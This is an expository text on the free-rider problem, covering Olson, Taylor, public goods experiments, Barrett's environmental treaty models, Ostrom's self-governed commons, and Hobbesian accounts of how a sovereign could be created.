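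Olson offers taxation as evidence of the free-rider problem. States can appeal to patriotism, a common culture and everyone's need for law and order, yet no major state in modern history has been able to support itself on voluntary contributions. If even states need compulsion, private organisations with less emotional appeal are unlikely to manage without some selective incentive.

Taylor objects that selective incentives explain how an organisation keeps going but not how it began. Somebody has to fund the first rewards, and whoever does so provides a public good for the group. Outsiders can sometimes fill this role. Taylor cites Samuel Popkin's study of Vietnam, where the Communist Party, the Catholic Church and two other religious movements won support by helping villages set up courts, insurance schemes and irrigation. But these movements must already have persuaded people elsewhere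 to contribute the resources they brought. Penalties raise a similar problem, because somebody has to fund their enforcement.

### Whether larger groups must do worse

Taylor's main criticism of Olson's claim about size is that adding members does not always reduce what each one gains. It does so if the good is at least partly rival, or if its cost unavoidably rises with the number of users. Suppose a shipowner would save 50 a year by building a lighthouse that costs 30 a year to run. He should build it whether he has ten competitors or a thousand, because their use of the light does not reduce his savings. A large group is therefore not necessarily latent, and even a group of two can fail to provide a good if neither member gains enough from contributing.

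The token game makes the effect of size look more general than it is, because dividing a fixed pool among more people makes the good rival. Suppose instead that every token given pays each player 0.5, regardless of group size. A player then always gains 2.5 by keeping 5 tokens, but the loss from failing to cooperate grows with the group. If everyone gives, three players get 7.5 each and five players get 12.5 each, compared with 5 if nobody gives.

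Olson admitted in a footnote that a large group could provide itself with a very cheap good in this way, but he thought such cases had no practical importance and that the amount would still be far too small. Each new ship makes a brighter lighthouse more valuable to the group, but the man who built the lighthouse has no reason to pay for a brighter one. This part of Olson's theory holds despite the criticism, because larger groups can fall further short of the best amount even when they are no less likely to provide some of the good.

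Taylor also objects to Olson's emphasis on whether members notice a contribution. In the three-player game, everyone can see who gave what, yet each player still does better by keeping his tokens if they play only once. Being noticed matters only if others respond. Olson says little about such responses because he treats contributing as a single choice, whereas most groups face the choice repeatedly.

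Taylor thinks that the most serious effect of size is on *conditional cooperation*, in which people contribute as long as others do. Suppose players in the original token game use permanent retaliation, so everyone stops giving once anyone keeps their tokens. With three players, a cheat gains 2.5 now and loses 2.5 in every later round, so the continuation probability, δ, must be at least 0.5 to deter cheating. With five players it must be at least 0.58, and in a very large group about 0.67. Larger groups can therefore still cooperate, but their members must expect the game to last somewhat longer.

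Mistakes are a bigger obstacle. If each person accidentally fails to contribute in one round out of a hundred, a group of three gets through a round without an accident 97% of the time, but a group of a hundred does so only 37% of the time. The larger group must therefore tolerate some failures, which lets members disguise cheating as an accident. A large organisation can reduce this problem by dividing into local branches small enough for members to keep track of one another.

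### When it can pay to contribute

The token game is a prisoner's dilemma because each token adds the same small amount. Many public goods work differently. A *threshold good*, such as a bridge, provides no benefit until total contributions reach a minimum. Suppose three players have 5 tokens each, and a bridge worth 8 to each of them needs two players' tokens. Players do not get their tokens back if too few are contributed to build the bridge.

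| Number of others who give | Give | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 13 |

A player should give if exactly one other player does, and otherwise keep the tokens, so neither choice is dominant. The game has one equilibrium in which nobody gives, and three in which two players give and the third uses the bridge without giving. The players could fail to build the bridge because each is afraid of wasting their tokens, or because each hopes to free-ride. Promising to return the tokens if the bridge isn't built would remove only the fear of wasting them.

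If the bridge needs all three contributions, nobody can free-ride, and the game becomes an assurance game. Hume's two-person meadow has the same structure. Taylor does not count assurance games as a problem, because he expects rational players to choose the equilibrium they all prefer. That seems too optimistic. If each of the other two players gives independently with probability x, a player should give only if 8x² is at least 5, so x must be at least 0.79. With ten players who must all give, x must be at least 0.95. Olson also describes how, when everyone must contribute, any member can ruin the project and is therefore tempted to demand a bribe for taking part.

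At the other extreme, a single contribution may be enough. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* retells Aesop's fable of the mice who would all be safe if one of them hung a bell on the cat. A self-interested mouse will never volunteer if the job is likely to kill it. If the job is merely unpleasant, each mouse would rather do it than have no bell, but would prefer that another mouse did it. Game theorists call this a *volunteer's dilemma*.

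Suppose the bell is worth 4 to every mouse, and any mouse that volunteers to hang it loses 1. A volunteer then gets 3 for certain, while a mouse that waits gets 4 if another volunteers and 0 if none does. If the mice cannot arrange whose turn it is and all volunteer with the same probability, they are in equilibrium when waiting is also worth 3 on average. This requires a 0.75 probability that at least one of the others volunteers. In a group of three, each mouse therefore volunteers half the time, because the other two then both wait with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

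| Number of mice | Chance that each volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |
| Very many | close to 0 | 25% |

By Olson's definition this group is privileged, since every member would provide the good alone. He recognised that such a group might fail because each member waits for another to act, but he doubted that the members would keep making this mistake forever. In a single encounter, however, waiting need not be a mistake, and the more potential volunteers there are, the more likely it is that nobody acts. Taylor therefore trusts Olson's prediction for privileged groups only where exactly one member is willing to provide the good alone.

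A person's best choice can also depend on how many others contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who would rather not pay towards a police force that millions of others support. Without police, the same person might gain a good deal of security by joining a few neighbours in a vigilante group. Because contributing is worthwhile when few others do, this is not a prisoner's dilemma, but the police force still has a free-rider problem.

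### Experiments with contributions

Economists have often had people play the token game for money, typically in anonymous groups of four or five for ten rounds. If all the players cared only about their earnings, and knew this about one another, nobody would give anything in any round. But people usually begin by giving around half their tokens. Contributions then fall, and by the last round many people give nothing.

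In 1988 the economists Mark Isaac and James Walker separated the effect of group size from that of the private return, the amount a giver gets back from each token. They compared groups of four and ten, with a return of 0.3 or 0.75. When the return was 0.3, groups of four gave about a fifth of their tokens on average and groups of ten gave about a third. When it was 0.75, groups of both sizes gave nearly 60%.

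A higher private return therefore made people give much more, even though a selfish player would still do best by keeping every token. Larger groups did not give less when the return stayed the same, which supports Taylor's criticism of Olson. At a return of 0.3, each token given produces 1.2 tokens in total for a group of four and 3 for a group of ten, so people may have given more in the larger groups because giving did more good there. This comparison does not support the claim that people care less about others' approval in larger groups, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the experiment as evidence for it.

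Also in 1988, James Andreoni tested whether people give in early rounds to encourage others to give later. He used groups of five and a return of 0.5. Some people stayed in the same group for ten rounds, while others changed groups after every round and so had little reason to build a reputation. Those who changed groups gave at least as much as those who stayed, though later, similar experiments have had mixed results. Andreoni also restarted the game without warning, and contributions rose again, especially in the groups that had stayed together. If people had stopped giving only because they had come to understand the game, the restart should have made no difference.

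A better explanation is that many people will give if others do. In 2010, Urs Fischbacher and Simon Gächter reported an experiment with 140 people in groups of four. Each person had 20 tokens, and each token given to the group returned 0.4 tokens to every member. Before playing ten rounds with changing partners, people stated how much they would give for each average amount the others might give, knowing that their answers could determine their pay. About 55% were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and 23% gave nothing whatever the others did.

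Free riders pull contributions down, but Fischbacher and Gächter concluded that contributions would decline even without them, because conditional cooperators usually give somewhat less than the others' average. Suppose everyone gives half their tokens in the first round, and in each later round gives 80% of what the others gave in the previous one. By the tenth round, they give only about 7% of their tokens. Resentment may make the decline steeper, since people dislike being "suckers" whose contributions pay for someone else's free ride.

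These conditional cooperators are not purely self-interested, because some of them give even to strangers they will not meet again. A group of purely self-interested agents would not start with this goodwill. In the basic game, a conditional cooperator can respond to a free rider only by giving less, which also hurts everyone still contributing.

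## Free-riding on the agreement itself: who joins and who pays for policing

Suppose an agreement binds everyone who signs it, so no signatory can promise to contribute and then hold back. If signing is voluntary, a party can stay out without breaking any promise and still enjoy whatever the signatories provide, so the free-rider problem returns when parties decide whether to join. It also returns when members need someone to watch for cheats and punish them, because that work burdens whoever does it and benefits everyone.

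### A treaty that four parties in a hundred sign

No third party can enforce a treaty among sovereign states, and states cannot force one another to sign. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) modelled how many states would join such a treaty, and a simple game in the same style shows the difficulty. A hundred towns share a lake. Each can treat its sewage at a cost of 3.5 to itself, and every town, including the one that pays, then gains 1 from the cleaner water. A self-interested town would lose 2.5 by treating its sewage, so it does nothing. If all hundred towns treated their sewage, each would gain 100 − 3.5 = 96.5.

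Each town first decides whether to sign. The signatories then do what is best for them as a group, and each outsider does what is best for itself. When one signatory treats its sewage, every signatory gains 1, but the treatment costs 3.5, so the signatories treat their sewage only if there are at least four of them.

| Signatories | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
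| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 50 | 46.5 | 50 |
| 99 | 95.5 | 99 |
| 100 | 96.5 | – |

A treaty of four is stable. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop treating their sewage, and the leaver's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0. If an outsider joins, its payoff falls from 4 to 1.5. In any larger treaty, a signatory gains 2.5 by leaving, because it saves 3.5 and loses only the 1 it got from its own treatment. A treaty of two or fewer could also persist, because no town gains by joining it, but its members would not treat their sewage. The treaty of four gives the hundred towns a total payoff of 386, out of a possible 9,650. Since its members do much worse than the outsiders, each town hopes that four others will sign.

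A hundred signatories might threaten to stop all treatment if anyone left, but nobody should believe them, because the remaining 99 would get 95.5 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping. If only three signatories remained, they would stop, because carrying on would give them −0.5 each.

Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, questions whether patient players can sustain full cooperation, as the folk theorem implies. He objects that the theorem assumes the parties will not renegotiate, whereas states often do. After a breach, they would usually do better to forgive it than to carry out a ruinous punishment, and with three or more players this can make full cooperation impossible. Barrett had already analysed a repeated game with renegotiation in his 1994 article. In both that game and a one-off participation game, he found that treaties improve little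 on no cooperation when many countries share the resource.

In the lake game four towns sign whether there are five towns or five thousand. With five, they achieve four fifths of the possible gain. The cost of treatment also matters, in a rather discouraging way:

| Cost of treatment | Signatories | What each town would get if all took part | Share of the possible total gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
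| 3.5 | 4 | 96.5 | 4% |
| 20.5 | 21 | 79.5 | 21% |
| 80.5 | 81 | 19.5 | 81% |

The treaty works best when there is little to gain from it. Barrett reports a similar result from more general models, where cooperation is often hardest to sustain when it would do the most good.

### Joining and complying

States mostly comply with the treaties they sign. This may be because they value their reputation for keeping agreements, but they may also sign only treaties that require what they would have done anyway, or that require so little that they would gain nothing by breaking them. A state that finds a treaty too burdensome can also give notice and leave. In 2011, Canada announced its withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, when its emissions were far above its target.

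Barrett thinks negotiators should worry about participation first. The largest breach a signatory has reason to commit is to behave as it would outside the treaty, so a credible penalty that stops members leaving will also stop this breach. Milder penalties will deal with smaller ones. He criticises the Kyoto negotiators for spending their effort on emission targets before asking what kind of agreement they could enforce.

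Free-riding can persist even when every party joins and complies. Suppose the hundred towns each treat 4% of their sewage, as agreed. The lake stays almost as dirty as it would be without a treaty. Each town gets 4 − 0.14 = 3.86, for a total of 386, the same as under the treaty of four. A town that left would save 0.14 and lose 0.04, a gain of only 0.1, so a mild penalty could keep it in. Barrett still prefers such a "broad but shallow" treaty to a "narrow but deep" one when spreading the work lowers its total cost, as it would with greenhouse gases.

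### Bargaining when attendance is voluntary

According to the Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, people who can bargain and enforce their agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights at the start. Under those conditions, if the lake is worth cleaning, the towns should be able to find a way of dividing the costs that they all prefer to a dirty lake.

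Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, reply that truly voluntary bargaining has two stages. People first decide separately whether to join, and then only those who join bargain. Even if the bargaining goes perfectly, it may leave out most of the people who benefit.

Suppose six neighbours each value a footbridge at 10, and it costs 35. Those who come to a meeting make a binding agreement to build it and split the cost if it is worth at least 35 to them jointly, so at least four must come. If exactly four do, each pays 8.75 and gains 1.25, while the two who stayed at home gain 10 each. If nothing marks out who should attend, there is an equilibrium in which each neighbour attends with a probability of about 25%. Four or more then turn up only about 4% of the time, so the bridge is rarely built, even though all six could have gained from it.

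In Dixit and Olson's model, outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs upset the efficient equilibrium. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (Hong and Lim, 2016) tested the two-stage game with people in a laboratory, and the outcome again fell short of full efficiency.

### Getting outsiders to join

Under a minimum-participation clause, a treaty takes effect only when a given number of parties have signed. If the lake treaty required all hundred towns, a town that refused would get 0 instead of 96.5, so every town would have reason to sign. But once 99 have signed, they could get 95.5 each by dropping the clause, and the last town would then get 99. If the last town expects this, it will hold out. It might also offer to sign for a payment.

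Trade penalties reduce the payoff from staying out. Suppose each signatory restricts trade with each outsider, lowering the outsider's payoff by 0.05. With k signatories, an outsider loses 0.05k but gains 2.5 by not treating its sewage, so it should join once more than 50 others have signed. Participation is then an assurance game, with one equilibrium at four signatories and another at a hundred.

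The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, bans trade in ozone-depleting substances between members and non-members. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other members hinted that they would restrict trade with it, and the hint worked. Poorer countries received payments towards the cost of complying, which made it easier to defend penalising those that stayed out. But these payments are also contributions, and Barrett argues that they mainly changed the problem from getting rich countries to cut emissions to getting them to pay.

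Trade restrictions hurt the countries that impose them, so countries outside a treaty may not believe its members' threat to use them. Barrett (2008) thinks outsiders believed the threat in the ozone case mostly because members had their own reason to restrict trade: production would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty. Climate change is harder because making almost anything releases greenhouse gases, and calculating the emissions from making every traded product is practically impossible. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett warns that trade restrictions strong enough to matter may lack both credibility and legitimacy. He recommends dividing the climate problem into separate but linked agreements.

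A club gives its members something it can withhold from everyone else. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, so they wouldn't need to calculate the emissions of each product. Members would still pay more for those imports, and non-members could retaliate.

### Who pays for the punishment

Someone has to impose these penalties. In the four-player token game, each player has 20 tokens, and every token given returns 0.4 to each player. A player who keeps all 20 gains 12 by not giving them. If the other players can spend tokens to fine him, and each token spent takes three away from him, then spending 5 takes away 15, which is more than he gained.

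If the fine persuades him to give 20 tokens in the next round, every other player gets 8. The punisher gains 3 after paying for the fine, while the two who didn't pay gain 8, so each of the three would rather someone else paid. In a large group where each token returned only 0.1 to each member, his next contribution would be worth just 2 to each of the others, and a fine big enough to deter him would cost over 6, so nobody would pay for it alone. In the last round a fine can't affect later contributions, so no self-interested player would pay for one in a group of any size.

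A *second-order free rider* contributes but leaves it to others to punish those who do not. Second-order free riders are harder to condemn than ordinary ones because they may be model members in every other way. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, observes that drawing up rules raises the same problem, because everybody benefits from the time that some members spend designing them.

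Members can pay in advance into a common fund for a guard, or for the cost of imposing fines, so that nobody has to confront a cheat alone. The fund is itself a public good, but the temptation not to pay into it can be much smaller than the temptation to break the original agreement. If a hundred villagers share a guard who costs 200, each saves only 2 by not paying, so a fine of slightly more than 2 is enough to make them pay. Once hired, the guard can collect that fine too. In 1986 the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi had groups of four play a contribution game with a fund that fined whoever gave least. People paid into the fund, and contributions to the group rose when the fines could be heavy.

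Excluding free riders is even less of a burden on the remaining members, who may gain from it if the good is rival. Hobbes relies on exclusion in his reply to the Foole, who loses his allies when they discover that he breaks his agreements. Exclusion fails when nobody can be kept from using the good, as with clean air, unless the group can deny the free rider something else he wants.

The group can also punish members who fail to punish, a practice the political scientist Robert Axelrod called a metanorm. Someone must then punish those who spare the non-punishers, and so on, but in a repeated game one rule can cover the whole series. Under this rule, players punish anyone who did not do what it required in the last round. A player who saves 5 tokens by sparing a cheat then faces a fine of 15. But the players must be able to see who failed to punish, and each must expect the others to follow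 the rule. If nobody expects this, nobody punishes, which is also an equilibrium.

### Talk, fines, and both together

Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are only words. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested this in a laboratory by comparing talk alone, punishment alone and the two combined. In each round, eight people divided their tokens between a safe investment, which paid a fixed 5 cents a token, and a shared resource, which paid less per token as the group put more into it. The group would earn the most by putting a total of 36 tokens into the shared resource. Self-interested players would put in 8 each, for a total of 64, and lose about 60% of the possible gain over the safe investment.

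Without talk or fines, people who had 10 tokens each achieved 37% of the maximum gain, close to what the theory predicts. With 25 tokens each they had more scope to overuse the resource, and on average did slightly worse than if they had left it alone. Ostrom gives these results for the 25-token game:

| Condition | Share of the maximum gain | After subtracting fines and the cost of imposing them |
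|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | −3% | – |
| Discussion before every round | 62% | – |
| Fines only | 39% | No improvement on the first row |
| One discussion, then fines | 85% | 69% |

Players agreed on a joint plan face to face, then returned to their terminals and decided in private. They learned only the group total, so they could tell that someone had cheated but not who. Players with 10 tokens broke their agreements in 5% of decisions and earned nearly everything available, while those with 25 tokens broke them in 13%. Open complaints that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" often got the cheat to follow the agreement again.

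In the fining rounds, players could see what each player had invested, and could pay 5 to 20 cents to take 10 to 80 cents from another player. They did this often, although the theory predicted that nobody would, and they did it more when the fee was low relative to the fine. Most fines went to players who had overused the resource, but a few seem to have been revenge by players who had been fined and guessed who was responsible.

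Six further groups of experienced players could decide whether to have fines and how large to make them. The four that adopted a covenant with fines reached 93% of the maximum and broke their agreements only 4% of the time, so they rarely had to fine anybody. The other two reached 56% and defected 42% of the time. Six groups is a small sample, and the ones that agreed on fines may have been more cooperative to begin with.

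The results on talk are a problem for Hobbes if his claim is about people in general. Nobody enforced the promises, the game had a known length, and most people kept their word when they could have gained by breaking it. Self-interested players would have treated the discussions as cheap talk, meaning announcements that cost nothing to make and bind no one. An agreement alone did better than fines alone. Later experiments disagree about how much punishment adds once people can talk. It added nothing in one public goods game, but in groups whose members had unequal interests, talk and punishment together did better than either alone. People in the unequal groups were also less likely to reach an agreement if they had already spent time fining one another.

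### Punishment among strangers

Ostrom's players stayed in the same group, so a player who imposed a fine might benefit from it later. Using the four-player token game described above, Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that people punish free riders heavily even when they get no material benefit, and that they punish more the further someone falls below the group's standard. In groups that stayed together, the possibility of punishment raised average contributions from under 40% of the tokens to about 85%. In groups that changed every round, it raised them from about 20% to nearly 60%.

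Fehr and Gächter (2003), in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, went further and arranged the groups so that no two people met twice. The 240 students played six rounds with punishment and six without, and each token spent on a fine took three tokens from its target. About 84% punished someone at least once, and about three quarters of the fines were imposed by above-average contributors on below-average ones. In the last round with punishment, 39% of students contributed everything they had, while 59% contributed nothing in the last round without it.

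These punishers paid to improve the behaviour of someone whom only other people would meet later. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger at free riders. The experiments therefore show that human groups get round the second-order problem because enough people are angry enough to pay for punishment. They do not show that self-interested agents can solve it, since an agent that cared only about its own earnings would never have imposed one of these fines.

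Even among people, the cost of punishment can cancel out the gains from cooperation, as it did in Ostrom's fines-only rounds. Punishment works better over many rounds, because once free riders take the threat seriously, the threat alone is often enough. In 2008 Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. People who could punish earned more than people who could not, but only in the 50-round games.

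Also in 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the four-player game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, keeping each group together for ten rounds. People fined free riders in every city. But in some cities they also spent a good deal on fining members who had given at least as much as they had, a practice known as *antisocial punishment*. Some of it was probably revenge for earlier fines. Where it was common, punishment did little to increase cooperation. With punishment available, people in Boston gave an average of 18 of their 20 tokens and people in Athens fewer than 6. Antisocial punishment was more common in societies with a weaker rule of law and weaker disapproval of acts such as tax evasion and fare-dodging. So private punishment seems to work best in places that already have good public enforcement, which a state of nature lacks.

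In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach ran a 30-round experiment with 84 people. Before each round, everyone joined either a group whose members could reward and fine one another or a group whose members could not. At first, only about a third chose the group with fines. Its members soon contributed nearly everything, while contributions in the other group fell towards zero. By the end, over 90% of people had moved to the group with fines. Unlike Hobbes's subjects, they could move freely and compare the earnings in both groups.

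### Commons that users govern themselves

Outside the laboratory, Ostrom and her colleagues collected hundreds of case studies of fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that many people share. Some groups had ruined their resource, but many had kept it in good condition for generations under rules of their own. The specific rules varied enormously (there were 27 kinds of rule just for deciding who could use a resource), and Ostrom could not link success to any one of them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed broader conditions that the long-lived systems tended to share. A later version of the list runs roughly as follows:

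- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and users pay in proportion to what they get.
- Most users have a say in changing the rules.
- The users, or monitors who answer to them, keep watch on the resource and on each other.
- Penalties start very low and rise for repeat offenders.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government recognises their right to make rules.
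- If the resource is part of a larger system, they organise in several layers.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed over 100 studies of these conditions, and about two thirds supported them.

Several of the conditions make policing easy or give someone a reason to do it. When farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, the farmer whose turn is ending would like to keep the gate open, but the next farmer is already waiting there. The next farmer watches him to protect his own turn, and the whole group benefits. In some Japanese villages, guards on the common land could demand money and saké from anyone they caught. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Ostrom's work adds that users often help with monitoring for only modest rewards, and that monitoring works better when insiders do it.

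The penalties are also much milder than those in the theory of repeated games. Ostrom's team found no case in which users punished a breach by abandoning cooperation for good. A small first fine corrects an honest mistake without starting a feud, and others can believe that the group will impose it because doing so puts little burden on the group.

Ostrom uses this evidence against the view that users need an outside authority to impose rules on them. Across more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, farmers with canals of mud, rock and sticks got higher yields than those served by modern concrete systems run by government agencies. Juan-Camilo Cárdenas and colleagues ran a related experiment in ten Colombian villages, where people decided how much time to spend taking wood from a shared forest. In five villages they could talk to one another, while in the other five the experimenters imposed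 a rule that set the best limit and gave each person a 1-in-16 chance of being inspected. The villagers who could talk took less than those under the rule. This is evidence against weak outside enforcement, but the experiment did not test the strong enforcement that Hobbes thought necessary.

In the self-governed systems that Ostrom's team studied, users watched one another and punished people who broke the rules. Hobbes was therefore largely right that lasting agreements need penalties, but the penalties did not have to come from a single power over everyone. The groups that managed without one were mostly neighbours who expected to keep living side by side, and their rules often allowed access only to people with a local reputation to lose. They also depended on the states they lived in, perhaps more than they noticed. When many developing countries nationalised their forests and waters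 in the 1950s and 1960s, the local rules lost their legal standing. The governments had too few guards to take over the policing, so in practice anyone could take what they liked.

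## Enforcement by a sovereign or a dominant power

Hobbes called for punishments greater than the benefit of breaking a covenant. If offenders sometimes escape, the punishments must be greater still. A penalty deters a self-interested agent when its size multiplied by the chance of detection is at least equal to the gain from the breach.

In the three-player token game, a player gains 2.5 by keeping all 5 tokens. If an inspector catches one free rider in four, the fine must be at least 10 to cancel that gain (0.25 × 10 = 2.5). This would take everything a lone free rider has at the end of the round. If the inspector caught only one in five, the fine would have to be 12.5, which is more than he could pay from the game. A sovereign can impose heavier penalties than the organiser of a game because it can also take a person's other property, his liberty or his life.

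Inspection also uses up part of what the agreement produces. When all three players give, their total rises from 15 to 22.5, a gain of 7.5. If it costs 4 to inspect one player for one round, the amount left over depends on how heavy the fines can be:

| Largest possible fine | Share of players to inspect | Average cost of inspection | Gain left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 3 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 50% | 6 | 1.5 |
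| 4 | 62.5% | 7.5 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 100% | 12 | −4.5 |

Rare inspections with heavy fines are the cheapest combination, but they require an accurate inspector. If she fines contributors as often as free riders, contributing doesn't reduce anyone's chance of a fine, so the fines don't deter free riding. She also needs a reason to be honest. An inspector paid only from fines gains by inventing offences, because she earns nothing if everyone obeys.

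An enforcer's strength depends on how many people it has to punish at once. Suppose a hundred subjects would each gain 2.5 by breaking the law, and a sovereign can catch ten offenders per round and fine them 10 each. If no more than 40 people break the law, each offender has at least a one-in-four chance of being fined, so the expected fine is at least 2.5 and the offence brings no net gain. If all hundred break it, the chance falls to one in ten and the expected fine to 1, which is less than the gain. The same sovereign can therefore deter offenders while most people obey, but not once most people stop. This makes obedience an assurance game, which matters for how such a power could arise.

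### The covenant that creates the enforcer

People are supposed to create the enforcer through a covenant that nobody yet enforces. Braybrooke (1976), in *The Insoluble Problem of the Social Contract*, concludes that agents with the motives traditionally assumed would neither make this contract voluntarily nor maintain it. A government is a public good, so a self-interested agent may leave others to produce it even if everyone wants one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's defence of Hobbes maintains. Requiring only a majority to join does not solve this, because assembling a majority is the same kind of problem on a smaller scale.

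Braybrooke also separates two agreements that Hobbes tends to treat as one. People first agree to obey a sovereign who has not yet been named, and then they agree on who it will be, for instance by majority vote. Hobbes treats the first agreement as a commitment to whoever is chosen. Until the sovereign has power, though, that agreement lasts only as long as the parties want it to, and the people who lost the vote may no longer want it.

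Hampton (1986), in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition*, tries to avoid the circle. She argues that escaping the state of nature is mostly a coordination problem, although individual dealings within it may be prisoner's dilemmas. People have to coordinate first on a ruler and then on obeying that ruler. If this is right, they don't need to keep a promise against their interest, because each does best to obey once the others do. Obedience would be a convention, like driving on the same side of the road.

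Zenzinger, in *Critical Notice*, a review of Hampton's book, sets out her game for two people deciding whether to surrender to a sovereign already chosen. On the scale used here, with 3 as the best outcome and 0 as the worst, each person's payoffs are:

| | Other surrenders | Other resists |
|---|---|---|
| **Surrender** | 3 | 2 |
| **Resist** | 0 | 1 |

Someone who resists alone does worst, since the sovereign and the other person can combine against him. Surrender is better whatever the other does, so with these payoffs people do not need to coordinate. But the payoff of 2 for surrendering while the other resists assumes that the sovereign is strong enough to protect him with only one subject. A newly elected sovereign has only the strength her subjects give her. If nobody else obeys her, obeying is useless and possibly dangerous, and the game becomes an assurance game like the one with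 a hundred subjects. Hampton's answer is therefore much better at explaining why people keep obeying a sovereign whom others already obey than at explaining why they start.

### Choosing a ruler and arming her

Choosing the ruler is harder because each person wants to rule. Suppose ruling is worth 3, living under the other person 2, and having no sovereign 1. If two people name a ruler simultaneously and have no sovereign unless they agree, there are two pure-strategy equilibria, one with each of them in charge. If they can't tell which to aim for and both randomize, in equilibrium each names himself with probability 2/3, and they agree only 44% of the time. If ruling is worth 11 instead of 3, each names himself with probability 10/11, and they agree about one time in six. So the more absolute the sovereign's power is, the harder it may be to agree on who should hold it, which is a problem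 for Hobbes's case for an absolute sovereign.

A coin toss would help. It gives each of them an expected payoff of 2.5, and the loser does better by accepting the result (2) than by holding out alone (1). Hampton suggests successive ballots instead. People vote for themselves in the first round, then switch in later rounds to the candidate most likely to win among those they could tolerate. Mikelman (2014), in *Electing the Leviathan*, points out that "tolerate" can mean two things, since voters may favour the candidate who would govern best or the one who would reward supporters. He prefers the first reading because it gives an election an advantage over a lottery. Self-interested voters would consider the rewards too. All these methods assume that having a ruler is better than having none, which people who expect a tyrant may reasonably doubt.

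Hampton blames the war on short-sighted people, whom prudent people are afraid to trust. Zenzinger's main objection is that short-sighted people will not move their votes to a likely winner or accept a promise of future favours. Hampton must therefore assume there are enough of them to cause a war but few enough for prudent people to set up a government.

Zenzinger tests Hampton's account with mutual cooperation worth 3 and mutual refusal worth 1. A prudent person cooperates with another only if that other person is prudent and recognises her as prudent. Zenzinger's calculation adds the chance of meeting a short-sighted person to the chance of not being recognised, which counts some cases twice and produces probabilities above 1. Without the double counting, prudent people cooperate whenever the share of prudent people times the chance of recognition is above 1/4. If people recognise each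 other half the time, war therefore requires at least half the population to be short-sighted, and the prudent would be trying to impose a government on a majority. If recognition works only 30% of the time, there can be war even when four people in five are prudent, and those four could easily outvote and control the fifth. Hampton's account can therefore work only where people are quite bad at judging each other.

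The chosen ruler still needs people to catch criminals, dangerous work that everyone would rather leave to others. Hampton replies that this work is like a threshold good, where a person does better by helping if their help is decisive, so refusing is not a dominant strategy. In a large population, though, hardly anyone's help will be decisive. Paying the guards out of taxes is more promising, because guards can also collect the taxes. But the guards have to work before there is any revenue, so until they are first paid they must trust a ruler whom nobody can force to keep her word.

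A conqueror has no such difficulty, because his band is already armed and expects to share the plunder. According to Pomona College's course notes, *Political Philosophy Fall 2022* (2022), Hobbes has each subject covenant directly with the sovereign after a conquest, but not in an election. The defeated obey a power that already exists, which avoids the circle but leaves them no choice of ruler. Hume thought almost all governments on record had begun in conquest or usurpation.

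A state must also do more than help people coordinate. Barry (2010), in *David Hume as a Social Theorist*, rejects the reading of Hume in which social order rests on coordination alone. On Barry's reading, justice is a cooperative convention that solves a prisoner's dilemma, and societies above some small size need a state because nothing else solves such dilemmas among large numbers of people. A thief wants his neighbours to respect property while he steals, so he needs to fear a penalty before he will respect it himself.

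Hampton concludes that Hobbes's argument fails to justify giving a ruler power permanently. If a ruler is powerful only because people keep obeying her, they have in effect lent her the power and can take it back. Zenzinger reports that Hampton reads Hobbes's own text as falling back on this weaker contract, in which the ruler is the people's agent.

### A dominant state in place of a sovereign

States have no sovereign over them, but one state is sometimes strong enough to do part of a sovereign's job. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the depression of the 1930s became so severe because Britain was no longer able to stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. A stable economy benefits every country, including those that do nothing for it, so small and medium-sized countries leave the work to others. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability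 theory*, write that the leader has to keep its market open in recessions, supply money in a crisis, manage exchange rates and provide investment capital. In Olson's terms, a leader willing to do all this alone makes the group privileged.

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguishes a benevolent version of the theory, in which the hegemon supplies the good, from a coercive one, in which it makes others pay. Suppose some states benefit from naval patrols in a shared sea, and each squadron has the same cost (28) and the same benefits as a layer of Olson's sea wall. A hegemon with half the benefit would again pay for five squadrons. If it could force the others to pay, it would order eight and charge them the full cost.

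| Who supplies the patrols | Squadrons | Leader's net gain | Everyone else's net gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hegemon with half the benefit, paying alone | 5 | 60 | 200 | 260 |
| The same hegemon, making the others pay | 8 | 260 | 36 | 296 |
| Weaker leader with 45%, paying alone | 4 | 41 | 187 | 228 |
| Weaker leader and a runner-up with 30% | 7 | 52.5 | 241.5 | 294 |

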